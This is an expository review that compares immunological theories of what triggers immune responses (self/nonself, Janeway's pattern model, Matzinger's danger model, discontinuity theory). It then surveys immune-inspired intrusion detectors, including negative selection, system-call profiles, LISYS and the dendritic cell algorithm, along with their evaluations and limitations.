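Pradeu and Cooper set out what each model predicts, following a comparison Matzinger published in 2002. The useful cases for an experiment are those where the predictions differ.

| What the immune system meets | Self/nonself model | Janeway's model | Danger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy body tissue | No response | No response | No response |
| Injured body tissue | No response | No response | Response |
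| Harmless foreign matter without microbial patterns | Response | No response | No response |
| Harmless foreign matter with microbial patterns | Response | Response | No response |
| Harmful foreign matter without microbial patterns | Response | No response | Response |
| Harmful foreign matter with microbial patterns | Response | Response | Response |

Medawar's experiments on newborn mice had been among the best evidence that the immune system learns early in life what to tolerate. Matzinger offered a different explanation in 1994. A newborn mouse has few T cells, and the spleen or bone marrow cells that experimenters inject include far more B cells than dendritic cells. B cells can display antigens, but Matzinger argued that they cannot give the second signal to a T cell that has never been active. The injected B cells would therefore kill the few T cells that recognized them.

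Fuchs and Matzinger had already tested this idea in 1992 by injecting B cells from male mice into females, whose T cells can recognise the male antigen H-Y. Females that had never been exposed to the antigen became tolerant of it, but those already immunised against it responded more strongly. If the idea also explained Medawar's results, a newborn should respond to donor cells when the right kind of cell presented the antigen.

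Ridge, Fuchs and Matzinger (1996), in *Neonatal tolerance revisited*, tested this by giving newborn female mice dendritic cells from males. The mice became immunised against the male antigen instead of tolerant of it. The team concluded that the type of antigen-presenting cell decides the outcome and that newborn T cells have no special tendency towards tolerance. A later transplant experiment supports this conclusion. Newborn mice injected with spleen cells carrying a donor strain's antigens later accepted skin from that strain, but they rejected it if the injection also contained an antibody that activates antigen-presenting cells.

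A competing explanation is that what looks like tolerance in newborns is a different type of immune response. Forsthuber, Yip and Lehmann (1996), in *Induction of TH1 and TH2 Immunity in Neonatal Mice*, repeated the standard procedure for making newborns tolerant of a protein and found a vigorous response from type 2 helper T cells, which mainly promote antibody production. This is consistent with Ridge and colleagues' view that newborns can respond, but not with the idea that the matching T cells die.

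Neither experiment shows that injury is the trigger. Ridge and colleagues changed which cells presented the antigen, and those cells are just as important in Janeway's model. A better test would use foreign tissue that is uninjured and free of microbes. Both Janeway's model and Matzinger's predict no immune response to such tissue.

Adam Bingaman and colleagues attempted this in 2000, in *Vigorous allograft rejection in the absence of danger*. They transplanted skin and hearts from another strain into mice that could not make T cells or B cells. Without T cells to reject them, the grafts healed until the team could find no sign of inflammation. When the researchers then supplied T cells, the mice rejected the grafts vigorously. Mice also rejected healed grafts when they made new T cells at a more natural pace from transplanted bone. This second result helps answer the objection that T cells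 transferred into an empty immune system multiply rapidly and can start to behave like experienced cells, which are easier to activate. The findings are hard to reconcile with the danger model unless the healed grafts were still producing an alarm signal that nobody had detected.

### Surgery as the source of the alarm

Matzinger attributed the rejection of ordinary transplants partly to injury from surgery. Cutting and moving an organ damages it, which activates dendritic cells inside the organ, and these cells carry the donor's antigens to the recipient's T cells. Kevin Lafferty's group found evidence for part of this by removing the donor's white blood cells from thyroid and pancreas tissue before transplanting it. The recipients did not reject the tissue, although it still carried foreign antigens. If the researchers added fresh antigen-presenting cells from the donor at about the time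 of the operation, rejection followed quickly. If they waited long enough before adding the cells, the recipients had become tolerant and the cells no longer caused rejection.

These experiments are good evidence that foreign antigens need a second signal to provoke rejection. They are weaker evidence that injury produces this signal, because the operation also injured the grafts that survived.

Pradeu and Cooper object that surgeons can graft a patient's own skin onto another part of the body without causing rejection. Matzinger can reasonably answer, using the two-signal rule, that the wound supplies the second signal but few of the patient's T cells match the skin. Those that do should die when they meet healthy skin elsewhere. But this answer restores some importance to the distinction between self and nonself, because it relies on whether the antigens are foreign to explain why this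 graft differs from one taken from another person.

Late rejection is harder for the theory to explain. Some patients who stop taking cyclosporin, a drug that suppresses T cells, reject organs they have carried for more than twenty years. By then the surgical wounds have long healed, and according to the theory the recipient should have become tolerant of the organ. Matzinger blames the drug, which blocks the first signal and so prevents T cells both from becoming active and from dying, as they would if they received that signal alone.

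In an experiment that supports this explanation, rats received foreign livers and took cyclosporin for two weeks. If the researchers added skin from the donor strain within four weeks of stopping the drug, the rats rejected the skin and then the liver as well. If they added it at eight weeks, the rats rejected the skin but kept the liver. Apparently, a tissue could induce tolerance once the drug was gone. This helps explain why the dangerous T cells survive in patients who take cyclosporin for decades, but it does not explain what activates those cells when there is no fresh wound. An infection of the organ might activate them, but someone would have to show that one had occurred.

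### Whether "danger" means anything definite

Danger theory explains nothing if investigators can find some danger behind every immune response after the fact. Pradeu and Cooper consider this risk of circularity serious and point out that Matzinger and colleagues used "danger", "damage", "stress", "injury" and "necrosis" interchangeably. But a cell can die by necrosis without harming the organism's tissues, and a transplanted kidney benefits the patient even though it counts as dangerous under the theory because of the surgery.

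Tumours show how the loose definition can cause problems. Matzinger originally argued that the immune system ignores tumours because they consist of healthy, growing cells that send no alarm, and she counted this as a success for the model. Later research showed that the immune system does respond to tumours and eliminates many of them. A supporter could now say that tumours do send alarms, and work on fruit flies suggests that tumours and wounds provoke similar responses. But the theory would then be compatible with the immune system either responding to tumours or ignoring them, so it would not have predicted either outcome.

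Matzinger wrote in the 1994 paper that the danger perspective was not "refutable", but also that the whole model would come "crashing down" if T cells did not die after meeting tissue that could not give the second signal. The narrower claim about T cells is a prediction that experiments can contradict. *The danger model* (Matzinger, 2002) describes an immune system more concerned with things that do damage than with those that are foreign, and Pradeu and Cooper recommend the name "damage theory" for the same reason. Researchers can look for burst cells and measure uric acid without first checking whether an immune response occurred. Someone who builds a misuse monitor around damage likewise has to specify in advance which events count as damage.

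The more exact version is easier to test, and it runs into several problems:

- **Responses without damage.** Some microbial patterns provoke a response although no tissue has suffered. Gallucci and Matzinger (2001), in *Danger signals*, allowed for this by counting molecules from microbes as danger signals too. That brings the theory close to Janeway's and makes it less distinctive.
- **Damage without a lasting response.** People bruise themselves without developing lasting immunity to their own skin. Matzinger expected a small response that fades as healthy tissue deletes the T cells involved. However, Olivier Joffre and colleagues found that inflammatory signals alone do not produce a functional T cell response, so a dendritic cell evidently needs more than general inflammation in its surroundings.
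- **Damage from the response itself.** Immune cells often injure tissue. If all damage triggered a response, one response would lead to another indefinitely. Matzinger's answer is that killer T cells make their targets die by apoptosis, which raises no alarm. This works for killer T cells but not for the more destructive kinds of inflammation.
- **Suppression.** Pradeu and Cooper find no satisfactory account in the theory of what activates regulatory T cells, since damage does not seem to do it.

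Gallucci and Matzinger suggest that some allergens contain enzymes that directly injure dendritic cells or other cells. Allergy therefore may not belong on this list, even though pollen and food seem harmless. This is a better kind of explanation than saying that the immune system mistakes pollen for a danger, because laboratory tests can show whether an allergen injures cells.

### Sudden change as the trigger

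Thomas Pradeu has also developed an alternative, the discontinuity theory, with Sébastien Jaeger and Eric Vivier. *The speed of change* (2013) proposes that the immune system responds to a sudden change in the molecules its cells encounter. In this theory, it tolerates molecules that are constantly present or increase slowly. In principle, it does not matter whether the molecules are foreign or accompany an injury.

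The proposed mechanism is that immune cells adjust to continuous stimulation. Natural killer cells, which destroy infected and cancerous cells, become less responsive when constantly exposed to a molecule that activates them. T cells can likewise lose much of their activity during a long infection. Immune cells respond strongly to an abrupt change because they have not yet adjusted to it.

The theory gives a simple explanation of several difficult cases. A transplant introduces a large amount of new material all at once, so rejection does not depend on the surgical wound. A slowly growing tumour may escape because the immune system adapts to it as it grows. Pradeu and Cooper mention gut bacteria that can provoke a strong response when they move to a different part of the intestine, even if they do no damage there. These bacteria were already in the body but new to that location.

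Of the three grounds for an alarm, this is a departure from normal, where "normal" means the recent past. As a result, a slow enough change raises no alarm, as with the self-updating profiles in NIST's *Guide*. Some long-lasting infections may survive this way.

The discontinuity theory also needs a measure of how large and how fast a change must be. Otherwise its supporters could call any change that provoked a response "sudden", which would be circular in the same way as "danger". Bingaman's healed grafts are also a problem for the theory, because in the mice that made their T cells gradually, the graft was there before the T cells, so those cells were not exposed to a sudden change.

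### The position in 2025 and 2026

Immunologists have accepted much of Matzinger's proposal, but not the danger model as a general theory. Most agree that injured cells can release molecules that start inflammation without any infection, as happens in gout, and that the state of an antigen-presenting cell strongly affects whether a T cell responds or becomes tolerant. The claim that every immune response begins with damage has much less support. Pradeu and Cooper judge that the theory explains responses to the body's own molecules and the role of antigen-presenting cells well, but explains responses to grafts, tumours and gut bacteria poorly.

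The older ideas remain in use alongside these. Duhamel and Salzet still count deletion in the thymus among the processes that underlie immunity, and Janeway's microbial patterns and regulatory T cells are part of the standard account too. Research on "trained immunity" has also shown that cells outside the T and B cell families can respond differently after an earlier exposure. The same molecule can therefore provoke different responses depending on the tissue, the person's age and earlier exposures.

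Most immunologists now explain immune responses by combining foreignness, microbial patterns, damage and suppression, weighting each differently depending on the situation. This fits the evidence better than any single trigger but is harder to test. Pradeu and Cooper admired the danger theorists for refusing to settle for saying that immune responses are complex and depend on context, because that is true but does not predict when a response will occur.

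## Computer monitors that learn normal behaviour

In the early 1990s most antivirus software searched files for signatures of known viruses, so it missed new ones. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues proposed a program that learns what a file normally contains and raises an alarm when the contents change. The program generates random strings of bits and discards any that match the file, roughly as the thymus destroys immature T cells that match the body's own material. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Anil Somayaji, who later worked with Forrest, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the immune system to a computer.

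### Negative selection as a program

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the protected file into strings of equal length. These are the normal strings.
2. Generate a random string of the same length.
3. Compare it with every normal string. Discard it if it matches any of them, and otherwise keep it as a detector. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
4. From time to time, compare the detectors with the file. Since no detector matched the original file, a match means that the file has changed.

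Forrest and colleagues used the r-contiguous-bits rule, which counts two strings as a match if they agree in at least *r* adjacent positions. If only identical strings matched, the program would need an enormous number of detectors, because a 32-bit string can take more than four billion values.

Suppose the normal strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and *r* is 2. The candidate 1000 matches 0000 in its last three positions, so the program discards it. The candidate 1101 matches no normal string in two adjacent positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0100, the altered string matches 1101 in the two middle positions and sets off the alarm.

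The number of detectors depends on how often two random strings match. For strings of length *l* over an alphabet of *m* symbols, the probability is approximately

$$P_M \approx m^{-r}\left[\frac{(l-r)(m-1)}{m}+1\right]$$

With 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, this comes to 13/256, or about 0.05. If *P*<sub>f</sub> is the acceptable chance of missing a random change to one string, the number of detectors needed is

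$$N_R \approx \frac{-\ln P_f}{P_M}$$

Missing 10% of such changes therefore takes about 45 detectors, however large the file is. Finding those detectors is the expensive part, because a candidate has to avoid matching all *N*<sub>S</sub> normal strings. The expected number of candidates is

$$N_{R_0} = \frac{N_R}{(1-P_M)^{N_S}}$$

The program has to try about 8,300 candidates to find its 45 detectors when there are 100 normal strings, and about 1.5 million when there are 200, which at 32 bits each is only 800 bytes of data. Each extra normal string adds about 5% to the number of candidates, so the number doubles with every 13 or 14 strings.

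A stricter matching rule reduces the number of candidates needed. Forrest and colleagues showed that this number is lowest when the matching probability, *P*<sub>M</sub>, is about 1/*N*<sub>S</sub>. For 200 normal strings, raising *r* from 8 to 11 brings *P*<sub>M</sub> close to that value. The program then needs about 410 detectors instead of 45, but it finds them among fewer than 1,300 candidates. However, the rule has to change with the amount of data, and a large file needs many detectors.

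The team checked the formulas on random data. With 128 normal strings and 46 detectors, the program tried 34,915 candidates on average, close to the predicted 33,561. However, it missed 15.7% of the changes, more than the predicted 9.4%. The formula treats the surviving detectors as a random sample of all strings, but they all have to fit into the space the normal strings leave free, so they probably overlap.

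Real files were much easier. The team infected a small DOS program, more.com, with a virus called Timid, which overwrites the first five bytes of a file and adds 300 bytes at the end. Two detectors caught the infection 73% of the time, and ten caught it in all 100 trials. The formula predicted that finding those ten would take roughly 100 million candidates, but it took about 7,300. Forrest and colleagues attributed the difference to real programs not being random strings.

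They thought the main advantage was that each computer can have its own random set of detectors. If five computers each have a 26% chance of missing a certain change, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.1%. This helps a network where the same virus attacks every computer, but not a single computer that an attacker has targeted.

### Changes that no detector can find

In the four-bit example, 1101 is the only one of the sixteen possible strings that survives as a detector. It matches eight of the twelve abnormal strings. Later papers call the other four (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010) holes. No valid detector can match a hole, because any string that matches one also matches a normal string, so generating more candidates does not help.

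The program also does not detect deletions, and it treats any virus already in the file during training as normal. Forrest and colleagues pointed out that a virus assembled from the file's own strings, in a different order, would escape detection too. They thought such a virus would be very difficult to write, and suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer. More generally, a monitor that looks only for departures from normal behaviour will miss intruders who imitate that behaviour.

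### Normal behaviour in a running program

A file that never changes is easy to learn. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) moved on to running programs, which make system calls. These are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file, read from it or reserve memory. The team recorded only the order of the calls, not details such as which file the program opened. Some recent detectors treat the tool calls of AI agents in a similar way.

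The method slides a short window along the record and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. One of the examples uses this normal sequence:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a look-ahead of three calls, the database records that "open" may be followed by "read" or "getrlimit" one place later, "mmap" two places later, and "mmap" or "close" three places later. It records the same information for the other calls. If a new run has "open" in place of the second "mmap", four of its 18 pairs are missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

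The program stores normal patterns directly and generates no detectors, so it does not use negative selection. Of the designs Burnet considered, it corresponds to a list of what the body contains, whereas the 1994 program corresponds to a list of what the body does not contain.

Most of the tests used sendmail, an email delivery program that attackers often exploited. The team wrote 112 messages to cover as many kinds of normal use as possible, such as long messages, forwarded mail and mail that bounced. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls or so. Sendmail's normal behaviour was therefore narrow enough for departures to stand out.

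| What the program was doing | Mismatches, window of six calls |
|---|---|
| Sendmail, normal use | 0% |
| Sendmail, attack that appends a message to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Sendmail, four runs of an attack that overflows its memory | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Sendmail, attack through an old "decode" address | 0.3% |
| Printing program lpr, attack that overwrites a file | 1.4% |
| Sendmail, two break-in attempts that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
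| Sendmail, two addresses forwarding mail to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

Every attack left some trace, but the forwarding loop, an innocent mistake, produced six times the mismatch rate of the "decode" attack. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the loop. The mismatch rate measures how unusual a run is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it does.

The study also gives no usable false-alarm rate. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold, and normal use scored 0% because they added every new pattern from a normal message to the database. They wanted to test the method on a mail server in regular use, where people would do things that the 112 messages had not covered. They expected the method to miss intruders who log in with someone else's password and attacks that grab a file just before a program locks it, because in both cases the program makes its usual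 calls.

### LISYS, a monitor for a network

Steven Hofmeyr and Forrest then applied negative selection to a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2000) describes their monitor, LISYS. For each new connection, LISYS records the address of the computer that opened it, the address of the other computer, and the port, a number that identifies the service in use, such as email. It encodes these as a 49-bit string and does not use the contents of the connection.

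Each computer has 100 detectors, and they match a connection if 12 adjacent bits agree. In place of a single training session, LISYS gives each detector a life cycle:

1. A new random detector spends four days on trial. If it matches any connection in that time, LISYS deletes it and creates another.
2. A detector that survives the trial raises an alarm only after about ten matches close together in time. It forgets roughly one match a day.
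3. A human operator then has a day to confirm the alarm. If the operator does nothing, LISYS deletes the detector.
4. A detector with a confirmed alarm can become a memory detector, which lives indefinitely and needs only one match to raise the alarm again. Other detectors die after two weeks on average, and new ones replace them.

The third step copies the second signal that T cells need. With this step, the operator can ignore false alarms and the monitor will correct itself. But if the operator is away for a day, the monitor loses the detectors that have just found a real attack.

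The team logged 2.3 million connections over 50 days and removed about a third of them. Much of the removed traffic went to web and file servers, which constantly deal with new computers and so have no stable pattern to learn. The remaining 1.5 million connections contained only 3,900 different strings. The attack data came from logs of seven real incidents on the same network. Most were probes, in which someone tries many addresses or ports looking for a weakness, and at least one involved a break-in.

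In simulations, LISYS detected all seven incidents and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. At 25,000 connections a day, that is about seven false alarms per 100,000 connections. By a rough comparison, this is fairly close to the rate of about one in 100,000 needed in Axelsson's hypothetical installation, where attacks were very rare.

Several parts of the design kept false alarms low. Requiring ten matches instead of one reduced them almost tenfold, and the operator's second signal reduced them by a factor of three. When the team shortened the trial period from four days to half a day, false alarms rose to 15 a day. Memory detectors helped LISYS detect repeated attacks. It detected 25% of a set of 1,000 abnormal connections the first time they occurred and 75% of the same set 20 days later.

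The simulated traffic made the false-alarm figure lower than it would be in real use. The team produced normal traffic by drawing at random from the 3,900 known strings, in proportion to how often each had occurred. No new computers or new connections between computers ever appeared, so the test left out a common source of false alarms. Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin (2006) object in *Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection* that the system does not retrain its detectors as a computer's connections change. This is not quite right, because LISYS continually replaces its detectors, but the published test did not show how well the replacement copes with change.

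Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledged other gaps. Their system would miss attacks on the web and file servers whose traffic the team had filtered out. Because an alarm requires ten matches, a patient attacker could avoid detection by making only a few connections or spacing them far apart. A fixed division into normal and abnormal also cannot represent events that are legitimate at some times but not at others.

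They also wanted to replace the human operator with an automatic response, but a false alarm could then cut off an innocent user. To prevent this, they suggested that the second signal should come from an indicator of damage, such as a drop in the network's performance. They had already followed Matzinger in describing the immune system's second signal as one that usually appears when the body is damaged.

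### The dispute over scaling

Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley of University College London doubted that three facts about a connection were enough, because an attacker who gains unauthorised access through an ordinary-looking connection would leave no trace in LISYS's strings. In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), they therefore described each connection by 33 fields, including its duration, the number of packets and any errors in the opening exchange between the computers. Each field could take ten values.

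The data covered only 15 to 20 minutes of traffic. Kim and Bentley divided it into 13 profiles and tested one of them, with 154 connections for training and 38 innocent ones held back. With *r* = 4, the formulas predicted that 955 candidates would yield the 535 detectors needed to catch 80% of attacks, but the program ran for a day without finding any. This was the opposite of the result on more.com, where real data had made detectors far easier to find than the formulas predicted.

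Raising *r* to 9 solved that problem, since about one candidate in three now survived. But each detector covered so little that even 1,000 of them, which took about 20 hours to generate, were not enough. They flagged between 14% and 16% of the connections in four simulated attacks, but also 12.6% of the innocent connections, so an alarm was almost no evidence that an attack was under way.

Kim and Bentley calculated that detecting 80% of attacks would take 643,775,165 detectors and about 1,429 years of computing. These numbers seem too high. For strings of 33 symbols, an alphabet of ten and *r* = 9, the formula in their paper gives about 71 million detectors, which would take nearly 160 years and still be impractical for 20 minutes of traffic. Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should only filter out harmful detectors, as it does in the body, while another process produces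 good ones.

Kim and Bentley's test combined two problems, how long it takes to find detectors and whether the detectors can tell attacks from normal use. Researchers have largely solved the first. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* (D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman, 1996) had already presented two ways to generate detectors in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the data. Kim and Bentley knew of both methods but objected that they rely on matching rules too simple for network traffic.

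Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor went further and showed that a program need not generate detectors one by one at all. In 2009 Elberfeld and Textor, in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, described a compressed representation of every valid detector. Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, replaced the detectors with an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and ends in either a "normal" or an "anomalous" state. It gives the same answer as the full set of detectors would. The time to build it grows in proportion to

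$$|S| \cdot l \cdot r \cdot |\Sigma|$$

where |*S*| is the number of normal strings and |Σ| the size of the alphabet. For the dimensions of Kim and Bentley's data, this product is under half a million, which is trivial for a computer. Checking a new string takes time proportional to its length.

Why this works is easiest to see with the r-chunk detector, a variant that specifies *r* adjacent symbols at one position and ignores the rest of the string. If a program had every valid r-chunk detector, a string could escape detection only if each of its stretches of *r* symbols also occurred, at the same position, in some normal string. The program can check that directly by storing the stretches found in normal strings, along with their positions. Negative selection then gives the same result as a list of normal patterns, much like the one Forrest's team had built for sendmail.

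In the four-bit example, r-chunk detectors close three of the four holes. The string 1000 still goes undetected, because its first half occurs in 1011 and the rest occurs in 0000. Every piece of the string is normal, so a faster program cannot fix this.

### Whether the method suits the task

A complete set of detectors does not reduce false alarms either, since adding detectors can only increase the number of strings that the monitor flags. In Kim and Bentley's experiment, the share of innocent connections flagged rose from 7.9% with 100 detectors to 12.6% with 1,000. Textor's later software, described in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, scores each string by the number of detectors that match it and lets the user choose how high the score must be before the monitor raises an alarm.

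Some versions of negative selection describe each item by a list of measurements, treat it as a point in space, and use detectors that each cover a region of that space. In *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) compared such a version with a one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that learns a boundary around normal examples. They found that negative selection needed both normal and abnormal examples to reach high accuracy, while the statistical method needed only normal ones. This weakens the main reason for using negative selection, which was that it could learn from normal data alone.

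A second paper from the same year, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, examined the string version of negative selection. It concluded that computer scientists had copied the principle from immunology too naively and that it was not applicable to detecting network intrusions.

Textor (2012) disputed the general verdict once faster algorithms made a fair comparison possible. *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* tested string-based negative selection on 14 real-world datasets against several other methods, including one that counts how often short runs of symbols occur. Negative selection did slightly better on average than any of them. This is good evidence that its poor reputation came partly from inefficient programs. It does not settle the question for network traffic, where it is hard to find a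 description of normal use that is detailed enough to reveal attacks and stable enough to learn.

### Why few organisations used learned detectors

The many other ways to learn normal behaviour had not done much better than negative selection outside the laboratory. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why, after years of research, hardly any network operators relied on anomaly detectors based on machine learning. Operators mostly used signatures, although machine learning was succeeding in areas such as spam filtering and product recommendations.

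Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and relies on those examples covering everything normal. They almost never do on a network, because traffic varies enormously from hour to hour even when nothing is wrong.

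Mistakes are also more serious in intrusion detection than in recommending books, where a wrong suggestion does little harm. An analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, and when attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Researchers had trouble measuring any of this because companies rarely share records of their traffic and the public datasets were old and artificial.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. LISYS can report that two computers have connected in a way they normally do not, but the operator has to find out whether this is an attack or something harmless, such as a new printer. The detector can't distinguish the two because it has learned nothing about attacks. Sommer and Paxson advised aiming a detector at one well-defined kind of attack and working out beforehand why that attack should look different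 from normal use. This requires some knowledge of the threat, so it loses part of what had attracted Forrest and colleagues, which was the prospect of detecting any foreign activity without knowing what it would look like.

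## The dendritic cell algorithm: danger theory written as a program

Hofmeyr and Forrest had suggested that LISYS could take its second signal from an indicator of damage. Other researchers then tried to build a whole detector around such indicators. Uwe Aickelin and Steve Cayzer discussed in 2002 what danger theory could offer immune-inspired software. In 2003 they outlined the Danger Project with the immunologist Julie McLeod and with Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley, who had found negative selection impractical for network traffic.

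They hoped to reduce false alarms. A detector built on danger theory would react to an unfamiliar connection only if the computer or network also showed signs of trouble at the time. Installing a new printer would not raise an alarm, because it causes no such trouble.

The project's best-known product is the dendritic cell algorithm, which Julie Greensmith developed at the University of Nottingham. *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer, 2005) presented the first version. McLeod's laboratory ran experiments on real dendritic cells, and the programmers used the results to set the weight of each type of signal.

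### Suspects and evidence

The algorithm reads two streams of data, which *Detecting Danger* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer, 2010) describes in detail. One contains the items the algorithm has to judge. In most of the security tests, an item is a running program's identification number, recorded each time the program makes a system call, so a busy program produces thousands of identical items. The other contains signals, which are measurements of the whole machine's condition, usually taken once a second.

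The algorithm classifies an item only by whether the signals were bad around the time the item appeared, and does not use its content. Greensmith and colleagues compare this to guilt by association. The algorithm therefore does not need to match strings or generate detectors, so it avoids the scaling problem of negative selection.

The signals come in three main types. Known-bad signals correspond to the microbial patterns in Janeway's model. In the tests on port scans, in which a program probes many addresses or ports for weaknesses, this signal was the number of "destination unreachable" errors per second. A scan produces many of these errors because it tries addresses where there is no computer. Danger signals, such as the number of packets the machine sends per second, are weaker evidence. Safe signals indicate normal operation and count against an alarm. One example is a steady sending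 rate, since the rate tends to vary more during a scan. A fourth type, inflammation, amplifies the other three but can't cause an alarm alone.

Despite their name, these danger signals are not evidence of damage. A computer that sends a lot of packets may be making a backup, and the safe signal measures only how little the machine's behaviour is changing. So the scan detectors combined matches to known-bad patterns with departures from normal behaviour, and their developers classified the algorithm as an anomaly detector. The algorithm could take signs of real damage as input, such as deleted files or disabled security logging, but the scan experiments did not use them.

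### From signals to a score

The original program had more than ten adjustable settings and made many random choices, which made its results hard to explain. Greensmith and Aickelin (2008), in *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, removed the randomness and kept only danger and safe signals. In this version, a "cell" is a small record containing a running total, a verdict and a list of items. The program works as follows:

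1. It creates a population of cells, usually 100, and gives each a different migration threshold.
2. When an item arrives, the program adds it to the list of one cell, taking the cells in turn.
3. When a new pair of signals arrives, every cell adds *S* + *D* to its total and *D* − 2*S* to its verdict, where *S* is the safe signal and *D* the danger signal.
4. When a cell's total reaches its threshold, the cell "migrates", as a real dendritic cell travels to a lymph node. The program records the verdict against every item on the cell's list, then empties the cell and puts it back to work.
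5. After all the data has gone through, the program averages the verdicts for each kind of item. A high average marks that item as the likely culprit.

The total measures how much evidence a cell has received in either direction, and the verdict measures which direction that evidence favors. The table shows a cell with a threshold of 10, first with weak safe signals and then with *S* raised to 3 in both steps.

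| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safe signals | *D* = 4, *S* = 1: adds 5 to the total and 2 to the verdict | *D* = 5, *S* = 0: adds 5 and 5 | 10 | 7, an alarm |
| Stronger safe signals | *D* = 4, *S* = 3: adds 7 and −2 | *D* = 5, *S* = 3: adds 8 and −1 | 15 | −3, no alarm |

The danger signals are the same in both rows. The cell also migrates after the second step in both, but the stronger safe signals reverse its classification.

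Suppose the cell with verdict 7 collected two items from a scanning program and one from a web browser, while another cell, with verdict −3, collected one from the scanner and three from the browser. The scanner's average verdict is (7 + 7 − 3) / 3, or about 3.7. The browser's is (7 − 3 − 3 − 3) / 4, or −0.5. A single cell's verdict cannot distinguish the two programs, because it applies to everything the cell collected. The algorithm separates them only if the browser is also active when the scanner is not.

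The original version scores each item by the share of its appearances that ended in a cell with an "anomalous" verdict. Here the scanner would score 0.67 and the browser 0.25. That version also gives a known-bad signal twice the weight of a danger signal, because about twice as many real dendritic cells matured after contact with microbial patterns as after contact with danger signals.

Cells with different thresholds collect evidence for different lengths of time. A cell with a low threshold ties its items closely to current signals, while one with a high threshold averages signals over a longer period, so a brief disturbance affects it less. The evidence collected over this time is the context the algorithm uses, and in the scan tests it usually covered only a few seconds.

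### An early test on medical records

Greensmith and colleagues first tested the algorithm outside security, on 700 records from a standard breast cancer dataset, with 240 in one class and 460 in the other. When all the records in one class came before those in the other, the algorithm misclassified only four. When half of the smaller class came at the start and half at the end, it misclassified seven. All the errors occurred where the data switched from one class to the other, because some cells had collected records from both.

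These results overstate the algorithm's accuracy. The programmers calculated the danger signals from the average values of one class, which required knowing the correct answers, and they chose a cut-off score that reflected the relative sizes of the classes. Greensmith and colleagues reported in 2006 that a later version made 57 errors on 700 records when the classes came one after the other. When the records came in random order, it made 349, about as many as random guessing would produce. The algorithm classifies each record largely by its neighbours, so it works only if similar records arrive together.

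### Detecting a ping scan

Computer activity often does come in such runs. The same 2006 paper also tested the algorithm on a ping scan, which sends a short message to many addresses to see which ones answer. The scan came from the monitored computer, as it would if an intruder had taken it over or an employee were misusing it. Someone logged in remotely, scanned more than 1,000 addresses with the program nmap, waited 30 seconds, and copied a 3.3-megabyte file to another machine as an example of innocent activity.

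With danger and safe signals alone, the nmap scan averaged a score of 0.84 over ten runs and the file transfer averaged 0.38. Adding the known-bad signal, a signature, raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.43, but the improvement for nmap was not statistically significant. In this test, giving more weight to the safe signal, the evidence that things were normal, helped much more. It left nmap's score at 0.83 and reduced the file transfer's to 0.18, which made a false alarm less likely.

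Greensmith, Aickelin and Twycross (2006) followed this up with 30 sessions in *Articulation and Clarification of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*. Ten contained a scan of 1,020 addresses, ten a file transfer, and ten only the remote login. They also ran the algorithm with pairs of signals swapped to test how much the choice of signals mattered.

| Program | Signals as intended | Known-bad and danger swapped | Known-bad and safe swapped |
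|---|---|---|---|
| nmap, during a scan | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Terminal displaying the scan's output | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Command shell, during a scan | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Login service, during a scan | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| File transfer, no scan | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

With the signals assigned as intended, a cut-off between 0.2 and 0.7 classified every program in the scan sessions correctly. In the sessions with only a login, every program scored zero. Swapping the known-bad and danger signals did little harm, but swapping the known-bad and safe signals gave every program in the file-transfer sessions a score of 1, a false-positive rate of 100%. The safe signal is high whenever the machine is quiet, so after that swap the algorithm counted a quiet machine as strong evidence of an attack.

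The team also tried the known-bad signal on its own, with each cell collecting only one item. In seven of the ten scan sessions every program scored 1, and in the other three there were too few errors to produce any score. Greensmith and colleagues concluded that a signature-like signal is not enough for detection. That conclusion is too strong, because a cell in this program cannot label anything normal without safe signals. A fairer test would have been a simple rule that raises an alarm when the number of errors passes a limit, but the study did not include one. The team also chose the cut-off after seeing the scores, and only a few programs were running in each session.

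The deterministic version gave similar results on one of the earlier recordings, which contained about 25,000 items. nmap scored 0.97, the terminal 0.83, the command shell 0.62 and the login service 0.20. The cut-off was 0.69, and the shell had scored just above it, at 0.71, in the original version. Greensmith and Aickelin called the shell and the terminal borderline cases because both had helped to run the scan.

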